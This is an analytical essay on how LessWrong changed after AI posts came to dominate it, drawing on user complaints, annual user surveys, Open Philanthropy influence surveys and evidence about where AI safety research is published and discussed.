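A member who was not convinced that AI would kill everyone said that people had once treated such doubters as potential allies, but now seemed to think them not worth talking to. The member accepted that the change might be justified, and compared their own complaint to objecting when a factory switches from making luxuries to essential supplies in a crisis.

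Many people in the same thread were happy. Several praised the separate votes for quality and agreement. One user, who wrote about fertility and genetic screening of embryos, found the discussion unusually good. Another, who worked on alignment and had spent years in academia, thought LessWrong was far better. At least six people said they had hidden AI posts or set the site to show fewer of them, and one of them sometimes forgot that others used LessWrong for AI.

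This last reader also suggested a reason to be careful with claims that the site used to be better. They had found LessWrong nearly two years earlier and read its best old posts much faster than members wrote new ones. Once they had read the old posts, good material seemed scarcer, even though the supply of new posts had not changed. Anyone who starts with a site's archive could get the same impression.

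A few people had more or less left. One, who had commented for about a decade, thought "marginal quality AI takes" had swamped the discussion of rationality. They now found better conversation on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, and in its chat group. This person still read LessWrong often enough to answer the question, but people who had left completely would not have seen it.

The open dataset of posts could partly fill this gap, though it would not explain why anyone left. An analyst could take everyone who posted regularly on subjects other than AI in 2021, see what share had stopped by 2024, and compare that rate with the rate among people who wrote about AI.

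### Newcomers who were turned away

One newcomer who could not get a post onto the front page would have preferred a clear rejection to downvotes, and compared the experience to "a death by a thousand cuts". They accepted that their posts had not been good enough. But they wanted the moderators to keep votes and criticism off rejected posts, and to mark the ones worth improving so that other users could help.

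Another newcomer, who had proposed a way to measure whether AI was aligned, wrote on the EA Forum about a confusing rejection. By their account, the moderators first said the post was too simple, then said it was too complex after the author added detail. A moderator explained that they had a policy of not reading such a post in enough detail to decide, and did not expect to approve any version of it as a first post. The author tried private messages and email, then put the idea in an open thread, and was banned.

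The author saw this as gatekeeping by an echo chamber. A reader on the EA Forum looked at the rejected post and replied that it was very hard to follow and its thoughts were "pretty scattered". The author accepted this and said they would have simplified the post if the moderators had told them the same thing. The reader's reaction supports the rejection, but if the author's account is accurate, this one frank comment was more useful to them than the whole exchange with the moderators.

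Automatic limits could also change how people took part. One user was limited because their last 20 comments, all in quiet discussions, had received no votes, so they started commenting on popular posts to raise their score. The limit was meant to encourage better comments, but it mostly rewarded this user for commenting where more people voted.

Some newcomers felt welcome. One with a background in psychology and machine learning found LessWrong in 2022 through a Twitter thread criticising it, and was delighted to see so much critical thinking about AI. They urged members to pay more attention to the harm AI was already doing, then apologised when they realised they had joined a "niche philosophy forum". A regular told them not to worry and said the forum was too sceptical of people with their background.

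### What the surveys add

Surveys can reach people who have no particular complaint. A volunteer called Screwtape, who also supports local meetups, has run an unofficial survey of LessWrong's users each year since the 2022 edition. He opened that one in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, and published the answers in *2022 Survey Results* that March. The table gives results from questions that were the same or nearly the same each time:

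| | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | January 2023 | December 2023 | December 2024 |
| Respondents | 186 | 558 | 279 |
| Had taken an earlier survey | 24.7% | 30.7% | 51.7% |
| Median time in the community | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| Had read all or nearly all of the Sequences | 39.7% | 38.2% | 41.1% |
| Had written a Frontpage post | 26.8% | 23.5% | 27.1% |
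| Worked in or studied AI | 18.0% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Came through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story | 28.8% | 28.5% | 21.9% |
| Came through Scott Alexander's blog | 9.0% | 16.3% | 17.3% |
| Came through a search engine | 16.4% | 7.5% | 8.5% |
| Likelihood of recommending LessWrong, out of 10 (mean) | Not asked | 6.1 | 6.0 |

Screwtape opened a fourth survey in December 2025 and planned to publish an analysis in late January. In June 2026, LessWrong's *Surveys* index still listed no results for it.

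The survey respondents were unusually committed. About two in five had read nearly all of the Sequences, and about a quarter had written a Frontpage post. Screwtape called the share who had written a Frontpage post an obvious result of who chooses to take the survey. The 279 people who answered in 2024 were about one in 10,000 of the site's estimated yearly users.

This may be why the newcomers of 2023 are hard to find in the survey results. Most people drawn by the news about AI either did not stay or did not take surveys. If many had become regulars and answered the survey, the median time in the community should have fallen, but it stayed at five years. The share who came through a search engine also fell by about half between the first two surveys, although one might have expected public interest in AI to raise it. The most common route was still *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*,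 a long fan fiction that Yudkowsky finished in 2015.

Most of the fall from 558 respondents to 279 was among people who said they had not taken an earlier survey, whose number dropped from 349 to 119. The number who had taken one fell only from 166 to 140, so the totals do not show that half of the regulars left. Screwtape had done less to publicise the 2024 survey, and people who already knew about it were probably easier to reach. Earlier totals are not reliable measures of the site's size either. The highest, 3,083 in 2016, came from a survey aimed at the "diaspora" of people who had moved elsewhere as well as at current users.

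People who worked in or studied AI made up less than a fifth of respondents in all three surveys, and their share did not grow. Interest in AI was wider. In 2024, 24 percent of respondents considered themselves members of the AI alignment community, and another 29 percent chose "sorta".

Screwtape's 2023 survey included a question from LessWrong's staff about whether it had been good for the world that the site had become "extremely heavy" in AI alignment content. On a scale from 1 (no) to 10 (yes), the 452 respondents gave an average of 6.7. About 74 percent chose 6 or higher, and 20 percent chose 4 or lower. Respondents could think the change was good for the world without enjoying it. The anxious reader who was close to blocking the site, for example, could have given it a 9 because they thought the warnings were necessary, even if they found them unbearable to read.

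The question about recommending the site is a better guide to satisfaction, and answers to it barely changed between 2023 and 2024. In both years about a fifth of respondents chose 9 or 10, and about a third chose 4 or lower. The 2023 figures leave out people who answered on the first day, because Screwtape then changed the scale and discarded their answers. He did not ask about the site's quality in the 2022 survey, so the comparison can't show whether people liked the site more before AI came to dominate it.

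Respondents could also describe the best and worst things about LessWrong in their own words. In 2023, "AI content" was a common answer to both questions. Other common complaints were that the site was an echo chamber, that people were arrogant, and that the posts were intimidating and a poor place for a beginner to start. The 2024 complaints were similar and again included too much AI. Screwtape did not tally the answers in either year. In 2023 he listed the ones he remembered seeing often, and in 2024 he had a language model summarise them.

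Complaints about too much AI, too much agreement and too little help for newcomers recur in both the surveys and the discussions. The surveys show that these complaints were not confined to people angry enough to comment, though some respondents probably commented too. Distress about predictions of doom was prominent in the 2022 discussion but was not a common complaint in the surveys. It may have been rarer, or the surveys may have undercounted it, since people who found the site too frightening to open were unlikely to fill in its survey.

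## Influence surveys and citations: is LessWrong still a centre of the AI risk debate?

Surveys of LessWrong's users cannot show how much the site matters to anyone else. In December 2025 its staff called it one of the biggest influences on how the world relates to AI, a claim too broad to check as it stands. A website could be a centre of the AI risk debate in at least four ways, and could lose any one of these roles while keeping the others. Researchers might publish their work there first, or publish elsewhere but go there to argue. Newcomers might discover the field through it, and outsiders such as politicians and journalists might get ideas from it.

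### What a major funder's surveys found

The most systematic evidence comes from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of work on AI risk. Its staff wanted to learn what had helped people into the careers the staff valued most, so that they could fund more of it.

In autumn 2020 Open Philanthropy sent a survey to 242 people and received 217 replies. Many of the respondents worked, or planned to work, on AI safety, biosecurity or building up the effective altruism movement. Advisers in these fields had recommended most of them. Advisers were supposed to recommend someone only if they would rather give up a one-off $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation than see that person barred from the field. Respondents got $200 each for a questionnaire that probably took about three hours.

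Respondents first described in their own words what had most increased the good they expected to do, and picked the four most important things. They then rated how each of 34 listed organisations, pieces of writing and meeting places had affected them. According to Open Philanthropy, an item earned 1 point for "slightly helped", 3 for "helped" and 10 for "helped a lot", and lost the same number of points for equivalent levels of hindrance. Finally, respondents named the three listed items that had helped them most.

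The analysts also multiplied each person's points by a weight, their estimate of the value of that person's career. A respondent with a weight of 200 who chose "helped" would add 600 points to an item's total, as much as eight respondents with a weight of 25 who gave the same answer. The staff stressed that these estimates were guesses, and some of the advisers who recommended respondents worked at organisations on the list.

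Eli Rose, who ran the survey with a colleague, put LessWrong in a "second tier" of influences, along with OpenAI and CFAR. It matched the leaders on some measures but was far behind them on others. The first tier included the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, local and university effective altruism groups, and the writings of Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Respondents were supposed to credit Yudkowsky's essays separately from LessWrong, so the site's score leaves out the essays that first made it famous.

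A place in the second tier is hard to interpret because the rankings depended so much on how the question was asked. Open Philanthropy itself came first or second when respondents saw the list, but 13th or 15th when they named influences unaided. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth answered inconsistently, naming one organisation, text or meeting place among the most important influences in their lives and then preferring a different one when choosing from the list.

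The results also reflect an earlier period than the survey's date suggests. Rose thought most of the effects respondents reported had happened between 2015 and 2018. For much of that time LessWrong was in decline or newly relaunched, and AI would not dominate its posts until years later.

Lightcone Infrastructure published a more flattering calculation from the same survey, in which Open Philanthropy had divided each organisation's costs by its weighted points. LessWrong had cost $46 per point since its relaunch, compared with $88 for 80,000 Hours and $273 for CFAR. Only SPARC, a largely volunteer-run programme, did better, at $9. These figures are compatible with a second-tier ranking, because a small website can have less total influence than a large careers organisation but more per dollar spent.

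In 2023 Open Philanthropy surveyed about 350 people whom it considered among the most promising in reducing global catastrophic risks. Respondents again went through a long list of named influences, and this time they chose their top four. Lightcone Infrastructure published some of the counts, rounded to the nearest five, and divided them by its own estimates of what each project had spent:

| Influence | Times chosen | Share of about 350 respondents | Mentions per $1 million |
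|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 125 | 36% | 6.4 |
| University groups | 90 | 26% | About 5 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 70 | 20% | 3.6 |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 45 | 13% | Not estimated |
| LessWrong, without Yudkowsky | 40 | 11% | 6.8, with Lightcone's other work |
| Lightcone's other work | 15 | 4% | Included above |

About one respondent in nine named LessWrong among their top four influences. Adding Yudkowsky's writing would raise the share to between 13 and 24 percent, depending on how many people chose both. The site was a substantial influence on this group, but about three times as many people named 80,000 Hours as a top influence.

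Lightcone's lead over 80,000 Hours in the last column is so small that rounding could account for all of it. If the two Lightcone counts were really 38 and 13, its figure would fall to about 6.3. Lightcone joked that its "totally objective table" makes it the best thing to fund, but it also called the calculation "an abuse of numbers" and concluded only that it was competitive with the best.

### Rose's cautions

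Commenting on the 2024 appeal, Rose said that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had greatly helped bring people and knowledge into AI safety, and would probably continue to do so at least into the medium term. He was not fully independent, because he had worked on earlier grants to Lightcone. But unlike some other commenters, he did not feel personally indebted to LessWrong, and his employer's main donor had already stopped funding this kind of work.

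He first cautioned that Open Philanthropy had invited people because they were doing well in the field, so nearly all of them had benefited from something on the list. If LessWrong inspired ten students to work on AI safety and put off another ten with its tone, only the first ten could ever be invited to the survey.

Rose therefore doubted that the surveys had captured harms well, although they had asked about them. They may have missed some harms connected with the rationalist movement, which grew up around LessWrong. In 2020, even respondents who had stayed were more often negative about the ten items connected with the movement than about the others, though some of the ten did very well.

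Rose also asked what would have happened without the site. A respondent may truthfully credit LessWrong with a discussion that changed their career, but the same people might have had that discussion on another forum, perhaps a better one. Lightcone replies that much of the writing would never have become public. It cites a 2018 guide to the research plans of Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher. The guide's author might have understood those plans just as well without a forum, but Yudkowsky could not have answered the explanation if it had stayed in private notes. Evan Hubinger, who now works at Anthropic, has said that reading the guide was a major reason he came to work on Christiano's ideas.

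The reply is most convincing for 2018, when few people wrote publicly about alignment and they had few places to do it. By 2026, an author with something similar to explain could publish in a newsletter, on a research group's own website or on X, and could expect readers in any of these places.

### Where newcomers come in

The 2020 survey also asked people how they had first encountered the ideas behind this work. Open Philanthropy reported that personal contact was the most common route, and that 36 percent of first encounters involved another person in some way. LessWrong and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story accounted for a somewhat larger share than they did in a broader survey of the effective altruism movement that year. The site seems to have been a more common starting point for people who ended up in careers like AI safety than for effective altruists in general.

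In one of effective altruism's early surveys, LessWrong was among the three most common places where people had first heard of the movement, but by 2019 its influence as an entry point had clearly declined. Of those who joined in 2020, 17.1 percent had first heard of the movement from someone they knew, 16.5 percent from 80,000 Hours and 15.2 percent from podcasts, according to Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*. Many of these people cared mainly about poverty or animals, so the decline may not apply to recruits to AI safety.

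LessWrong has probably mattered more to people who had already heard of AI risk and wanted to understand it. Lightcone's staff say that learning the basics of alignment from public material took more than 200 hours in 2017, if it was possible at all, and 20 to 30 hours by 2020. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, wrote in 2020 that the Alignment Forum had improved the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10".

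Newcomers have since gained a more organised way into the field. Applications to the mentoring programme MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now almost as low as Harvard's, according to Transformer's late-2025 article *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Computer science departments have also taken up the subject, which a Harvard researcher told the magazine was a "super, super hot topic". A student can now enter the field through a supervisor or a fellowship and start posting on LessWrong afterwards, as several of 2022's new authors did. Such a student has already been recruited elsewhere and can use the site to get noticed.

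### Where research appears first

Lightcone Infrastructure claims that most of the high-quality alignment research on LessWrong appears nowhere else. Christiano, for instance, has his own alignment blog but published *What Failure Looks Like*, one of his most influential essays, only on the Alignment Forum. Rob Bensinger of MIRI said in 2021 that LessWrong had made him feel better about polishing and posting dialogues that MIRI had kept private.

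Even if the claim is true, readers can infer little from it about LessWrong's share of the field. Suppose researchers produce 100 good pieces of work in a year, of which 30 appear on LessWrong, including 20 that appear nowhere else. Most of the good research on the site would then be exclusive to it, but readers could find four-fifths of the field's good research elsewhere. Lightcone has not published the figures needed to do this calculation with real numbers, and its staff also decide what counts as high quality.

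The appeal's examples are also old. It came out at the end of 2024, but the 14 influential posts it lists, with praise from other researchers, all date from 2018 to 2022. At least one of them, on how an AI system might acquire goals its designers never intended, was also a research paper. The lack of later posts may only mean that people need time to recognise an important one. But when the staff returned to the subject in December 2025, they said they had little new evidence about intellectual progress, and guessed that the year's posts would not persuade anyone the previous decade had not convinced.

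Other accounts describe LessWrong as one of several places where safety research first appears. Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, reports that some alignment researchers publish their findings primarily or initially on LessWrong. Machine learning researchers in general also use arXiv, an online archive where papers can be read before peer review. Both appeal to researchers because they are faster than formal publication. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world".

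Institutes with their own websites can also publish there first and on LessWrong later. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's introductory case that advanced AI threatens human extinction, appeared on MIRI's site in February 2025 but on LessWrong only in August. MIRI once owned LessWrong, so this delay suggests that the site is no longer the automatic first choice. However, one introductory essay for the public is weak evidence about where technical research is published.

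Some work from inside the AI companies appears on neither LessWrong nor arXiv because the companies suppress it. Transformer reports that companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind restricted what their staff could publish or post online from around 2022, as they began selling products. A former OpenAI employee remembered policy, communications and legal staff searching papers and blog posts for unflattering implications, and said that this affected which projects people were willing to start.

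Independent and non-profit researchers still post new work on LessWrong. While defending the 2026 rules on machine-written text, Habryka mentioned new experimental research that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known safety researcher, had just published there. But in the same discussion, Habryka gave a more than 80 percent chance that useful, largely automated alignment research would come first from the AI companies. If he is right, much of the most important work of the next few years could begin inside those companies, where LessWrong has the least access.

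### Where researchers argue

There is stronger evidence that LessWrong is where people discuss such work. Rose considered LessWrong and the Alignment Forum the main place on the public internet for in-depth discussion of AI safety research agendas. Transformer, in an article otherwise critical of the field's habits, calls LessWrong "a de facto gathering place" for many alignment researchers and says both sites host detailed, good-faith and fast discussions that traditional venues rarely offer.

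Essays published elsewhere first can still be debated on LessWrong. *The Problem* had been public on MIRI's site for six months when it was posted to LessWrong, where it drew more than 200 comments. In December 2025 a researcher who had worked on alignment full time since 2021 wrote that they would not have made "a fraction as much progress" without LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which they valued as a community as well as a place to publish. The researcher was evidently sincere, since they were giving Lightcone everything they had set aside that year for reducing existential risk, but donors are a self-selected group.

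Much of the quicker conversation happens on X, formerly Twitter. Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026) describes researchers and executives debating new models, papers and job moves there, and sometimes breaking the news themselves. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter by the time of a machine learning conference. X and LessWrong only partly compete, since someone can announce a result on X and answer a long objection to it on LessWrong. But a researcher who wants attention from the whole machine learning field has more reason to start with X.

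Many academics take no part in the discussion on LessWrong. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal who works on safety, wrote on the site that some established researchers think its members are at the peak of "mount stupid", the stage at which people know little and feel certain. He attributed this view to claims the community had endorsed without enough support, such as the claim that AI systems will be "rational agents". In 2023 he reported why safety researchers outside universities did not publish in the usual academic venues. They said everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they did not know how to write such papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them.

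The first of those reasons is a sign of trouble as well as of a healthy forum, because a discussion can be excellent by its participants' standards and still miss what others know. Academics who study language processing have complained that newcomers to interpretability rarely engage with mainstream academic venues and so reinvent existing methods. LessWrong may be the centre of debate for one research community while a growing number of university researchers argue elsewhere.

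### Readers in power

Lightcone Infrastructure's boldest claim is about people outside the research community. It judged that at least four of the leaders of five big AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepMind and xAI) had "clearly been heavily influenced" by ideas from LessWrong. Lightcone was asking for donations at the time, which gave it a strong incentive to overstate its influence.

Some critics of LessWrong also say that it influenced the AI companies, and they have nothing to gain from Lightcone's fundraising. Kleske (2026), in *Rationalists*, traces the thinking behind OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind to the rationalist movement and regards this as a problem of accountability. Critics have their own reason to exaggerate, because a powerful movement is a better subject for an essay than an obscure one. Still, the claim is more believable coming from both fundraisers and opponents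 than it would be from either alone.

LessWrong's influence on these companies may not have made AI safer. A reader could learn from the site that superhuman AI was coming and decide to build it first. Lightcone accepts something close to this in its 2024 appeal, where it says its wider social circle has probably done about as much harm as good. Influence on the companies' leaders years ago is also weak evidence that they or their staff read the site now.

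Lightcone's other examples are open to several explanations. Matt Clifford, who chairs a British government research agency and helped prepare an international summit on AI safety, was struck that the risks people in China wanted to discuss were extremely similar to those in a LessWrong or EA Forum post. The Beijing Academy of AI, for example, used the same terms as such posts for AI systems that copy themselves and for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. But Clifford said he did not know how much of this was cause and effect. He pointed to unofficial meetings between Chinese and Western experts, which could have spread the terms without anyone in Beijing reading LessWrong.

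The term "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, began in LessWrong comments, according to Lightcone. Lina Khan answered an interviewer's question about hers while she was head of the US Federal Trade Commission. If Lightcone is right about the origin, the site's vocabulary can spread widely without people knowing where it came from. Patrick Collison, who co-founded the payments company Stripe, suggested that the writer Gwern might have had the best record of predicting AI since 2019. Gwern publishes on a personal website as well as on LessWrong, so the forum deserves only part of the credit.

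Counting citations would be a more reliable test of LessWrong's influence than collecting remarks, but no good count has appeared. Rose said in 2024 that he increasingly saw links to LessWrong in mainstream news articles, but this is one reader's impression. A useful count would compare links to LessWrong with the total number of articles or papers about AI risk each year, because growing coverage alone could increase the number of links. Even this count would miss people like Khan's interviewer, who use an idea from the site without linking to it.

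### Other routes to the public

In September 2026 the most widely seen argument about AI risk began on X. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on 8 September that he was resigning and explained his fears about safety in a thread. Axios reported that the post had over 100 million views within two days. LessWrong had 22 million page views in all of 2025. X counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen, while a LessWrong page view usually means that someone opened the page. The figures are therefore not strictly comparable, but no LessWrong post could have reached so many people so quickly.

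Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, a long attack on the rationalist community, thought that anyone who had recently started to worry about AI had probably done so because of that resignation letter. Yet Coxon himself had spent formative years in London's rationalist circles, according to Josh Marshall's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* in Talking Points Memo, which cited the *Wall Street Journal*. Marshall found the movement's popular ideas absurd and was uneasy that so many people who warn of AI doom belonged to it, but he cautioned that this did not make AI safe.

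This suggests that some of the community's influence no longer comes through its website. Someone can pick up the ideas at meetups in London, work at an AI company, and alarm the public through X without LessWrong being involved. Critics such as Duncan and Marshall write about rationalists and their beliefs, so their essays are good evidence that outsiders consider them prominent in the AI debate, but not that outsiders read the forum.

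The AI 2027 scenario is a clearer case because its visitor numbers are available. The website for this single document had about 5 million users in 2025, slightly more than the 4.2 million who used LessWrong, a forum with tens of thousands of posts. Lightcone's staff said that the US vice president read it, and estimated that articles, videos and social media posts about it reached around 100 million people. That figure is a guess. The two most popular videos account for about 13 million views, and the same person may have seen several items.

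LessWrong contributed to AI 2027, but how much is hard to measure. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, had published an influential LessWrong post in 2021 about what AI developers could do with vastly more computing power. Another researcher later credited that post with greatly affecting how he thought about AI timelines. Scott Alexander helped with the writing, and Lightcone built the website. Lightcone's staff claimed about 30 percent of the credit for the scenario's impact, because they thought its design and branding had greatly increased its reach. They attributed the other 70 percent to Alexander and the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, but gave no method for the split.

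Visitors to AI 2027 did not need to know any of this. They got a finished story rather than a forum where people might dispute it, although Lightcone's own staff thought its timelines were too short. The scenario reached the public well, but it could not replace the places where its authors had developed and tested their ideas.

Campaigners have gone to politicians even more directly. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, reported that the campaign group ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little over a year, and that 112 had backed its campaign on superintelligence and binding regulation. The group reached lawmakers through cold emails and the public through advertisements. Alfour published this account on LessWrong as an argument to other people in AI safety about how they should spend their time.

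### The influx and the growth of the field

The surveys cannot show whether the newcomers of 2023 or the chatbot text of 2025 reduced LessWrong's influence. Most effects recorded in the first survey happened before 2019, and the second covers 2020 to early 2023. People also take a long time to show up in such data. Open Philanthropy found that respondents had typically come to its advisers' attention two to four years after first hearing of the ideas, and Lightcone thinks a reader usually takes three or four years to become an active contributor. By that estimate, someone who discovered LessWrong during the excitement over ChatGPT would only become an active contributor in 2026 or 2027.

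The field's growth would have reduced LessWrong's share of the debate even if no newcomer had ever posted there. If the site doubled its output of important work while the whole field's output quadrupled, its share would halve. The field has probably outgrown the site in roughly this way. Since the start of 2024, Coefficient Giving alone has put more than $205 million into groups working on advanced AI, and many of those groups have their own websites, newsletters and press contacts.

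Two other changes that began at about the same time as the 2022 surge in AI posts are easy to mistake for its effects. AI companies tightened their rules on what staff could say in public, so an OpenAI researcher who stopped posting that year may have been following those rules rather than objecting to the newcomers. Elon Musk also bought Twitter a month before ChatGPT appeared. AI researchers had already been using Twitter for years, and the AI race that followed ChatGPT's release gave them much more to discuss there.

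The influx better explains changes inside the site. Some regulars said they wrote less or expected less from discussions, and moderators spent time on rejected submissions that they could have spent helping good authors. If enough researchers felt the same way, LessWrong could lose its role as a place to argue, which is the role best supported by the evidence. However, the available accounts come from a few dozen people, most of whom were still reading the site, and they do not show researchers leaving in large numbers.

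Publication records could help separate these causes. An analyst could list everyone who posted research on the Alignment Forum in 2021 and record where each person's work first appeared in every later year. If only company employees moved away, the companies' rules would be the likeliest reason. If independent researchers kept posting on LessWrong but stopped replying to comments, the newcomers would be a more likely cause. If both groups moved towards X or their own newsletters, that would suggest competition from other venues.

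LessWrong's influence may also have caused some of the influx. Journalists linked to the site in 2023 because people they were writing about had published there, and by 2025 chatbots were recommending it. The same reputation attracts both future researchers and people with chatbot-generated theories of everything, so the moderators could not have had the first group without some of the second.
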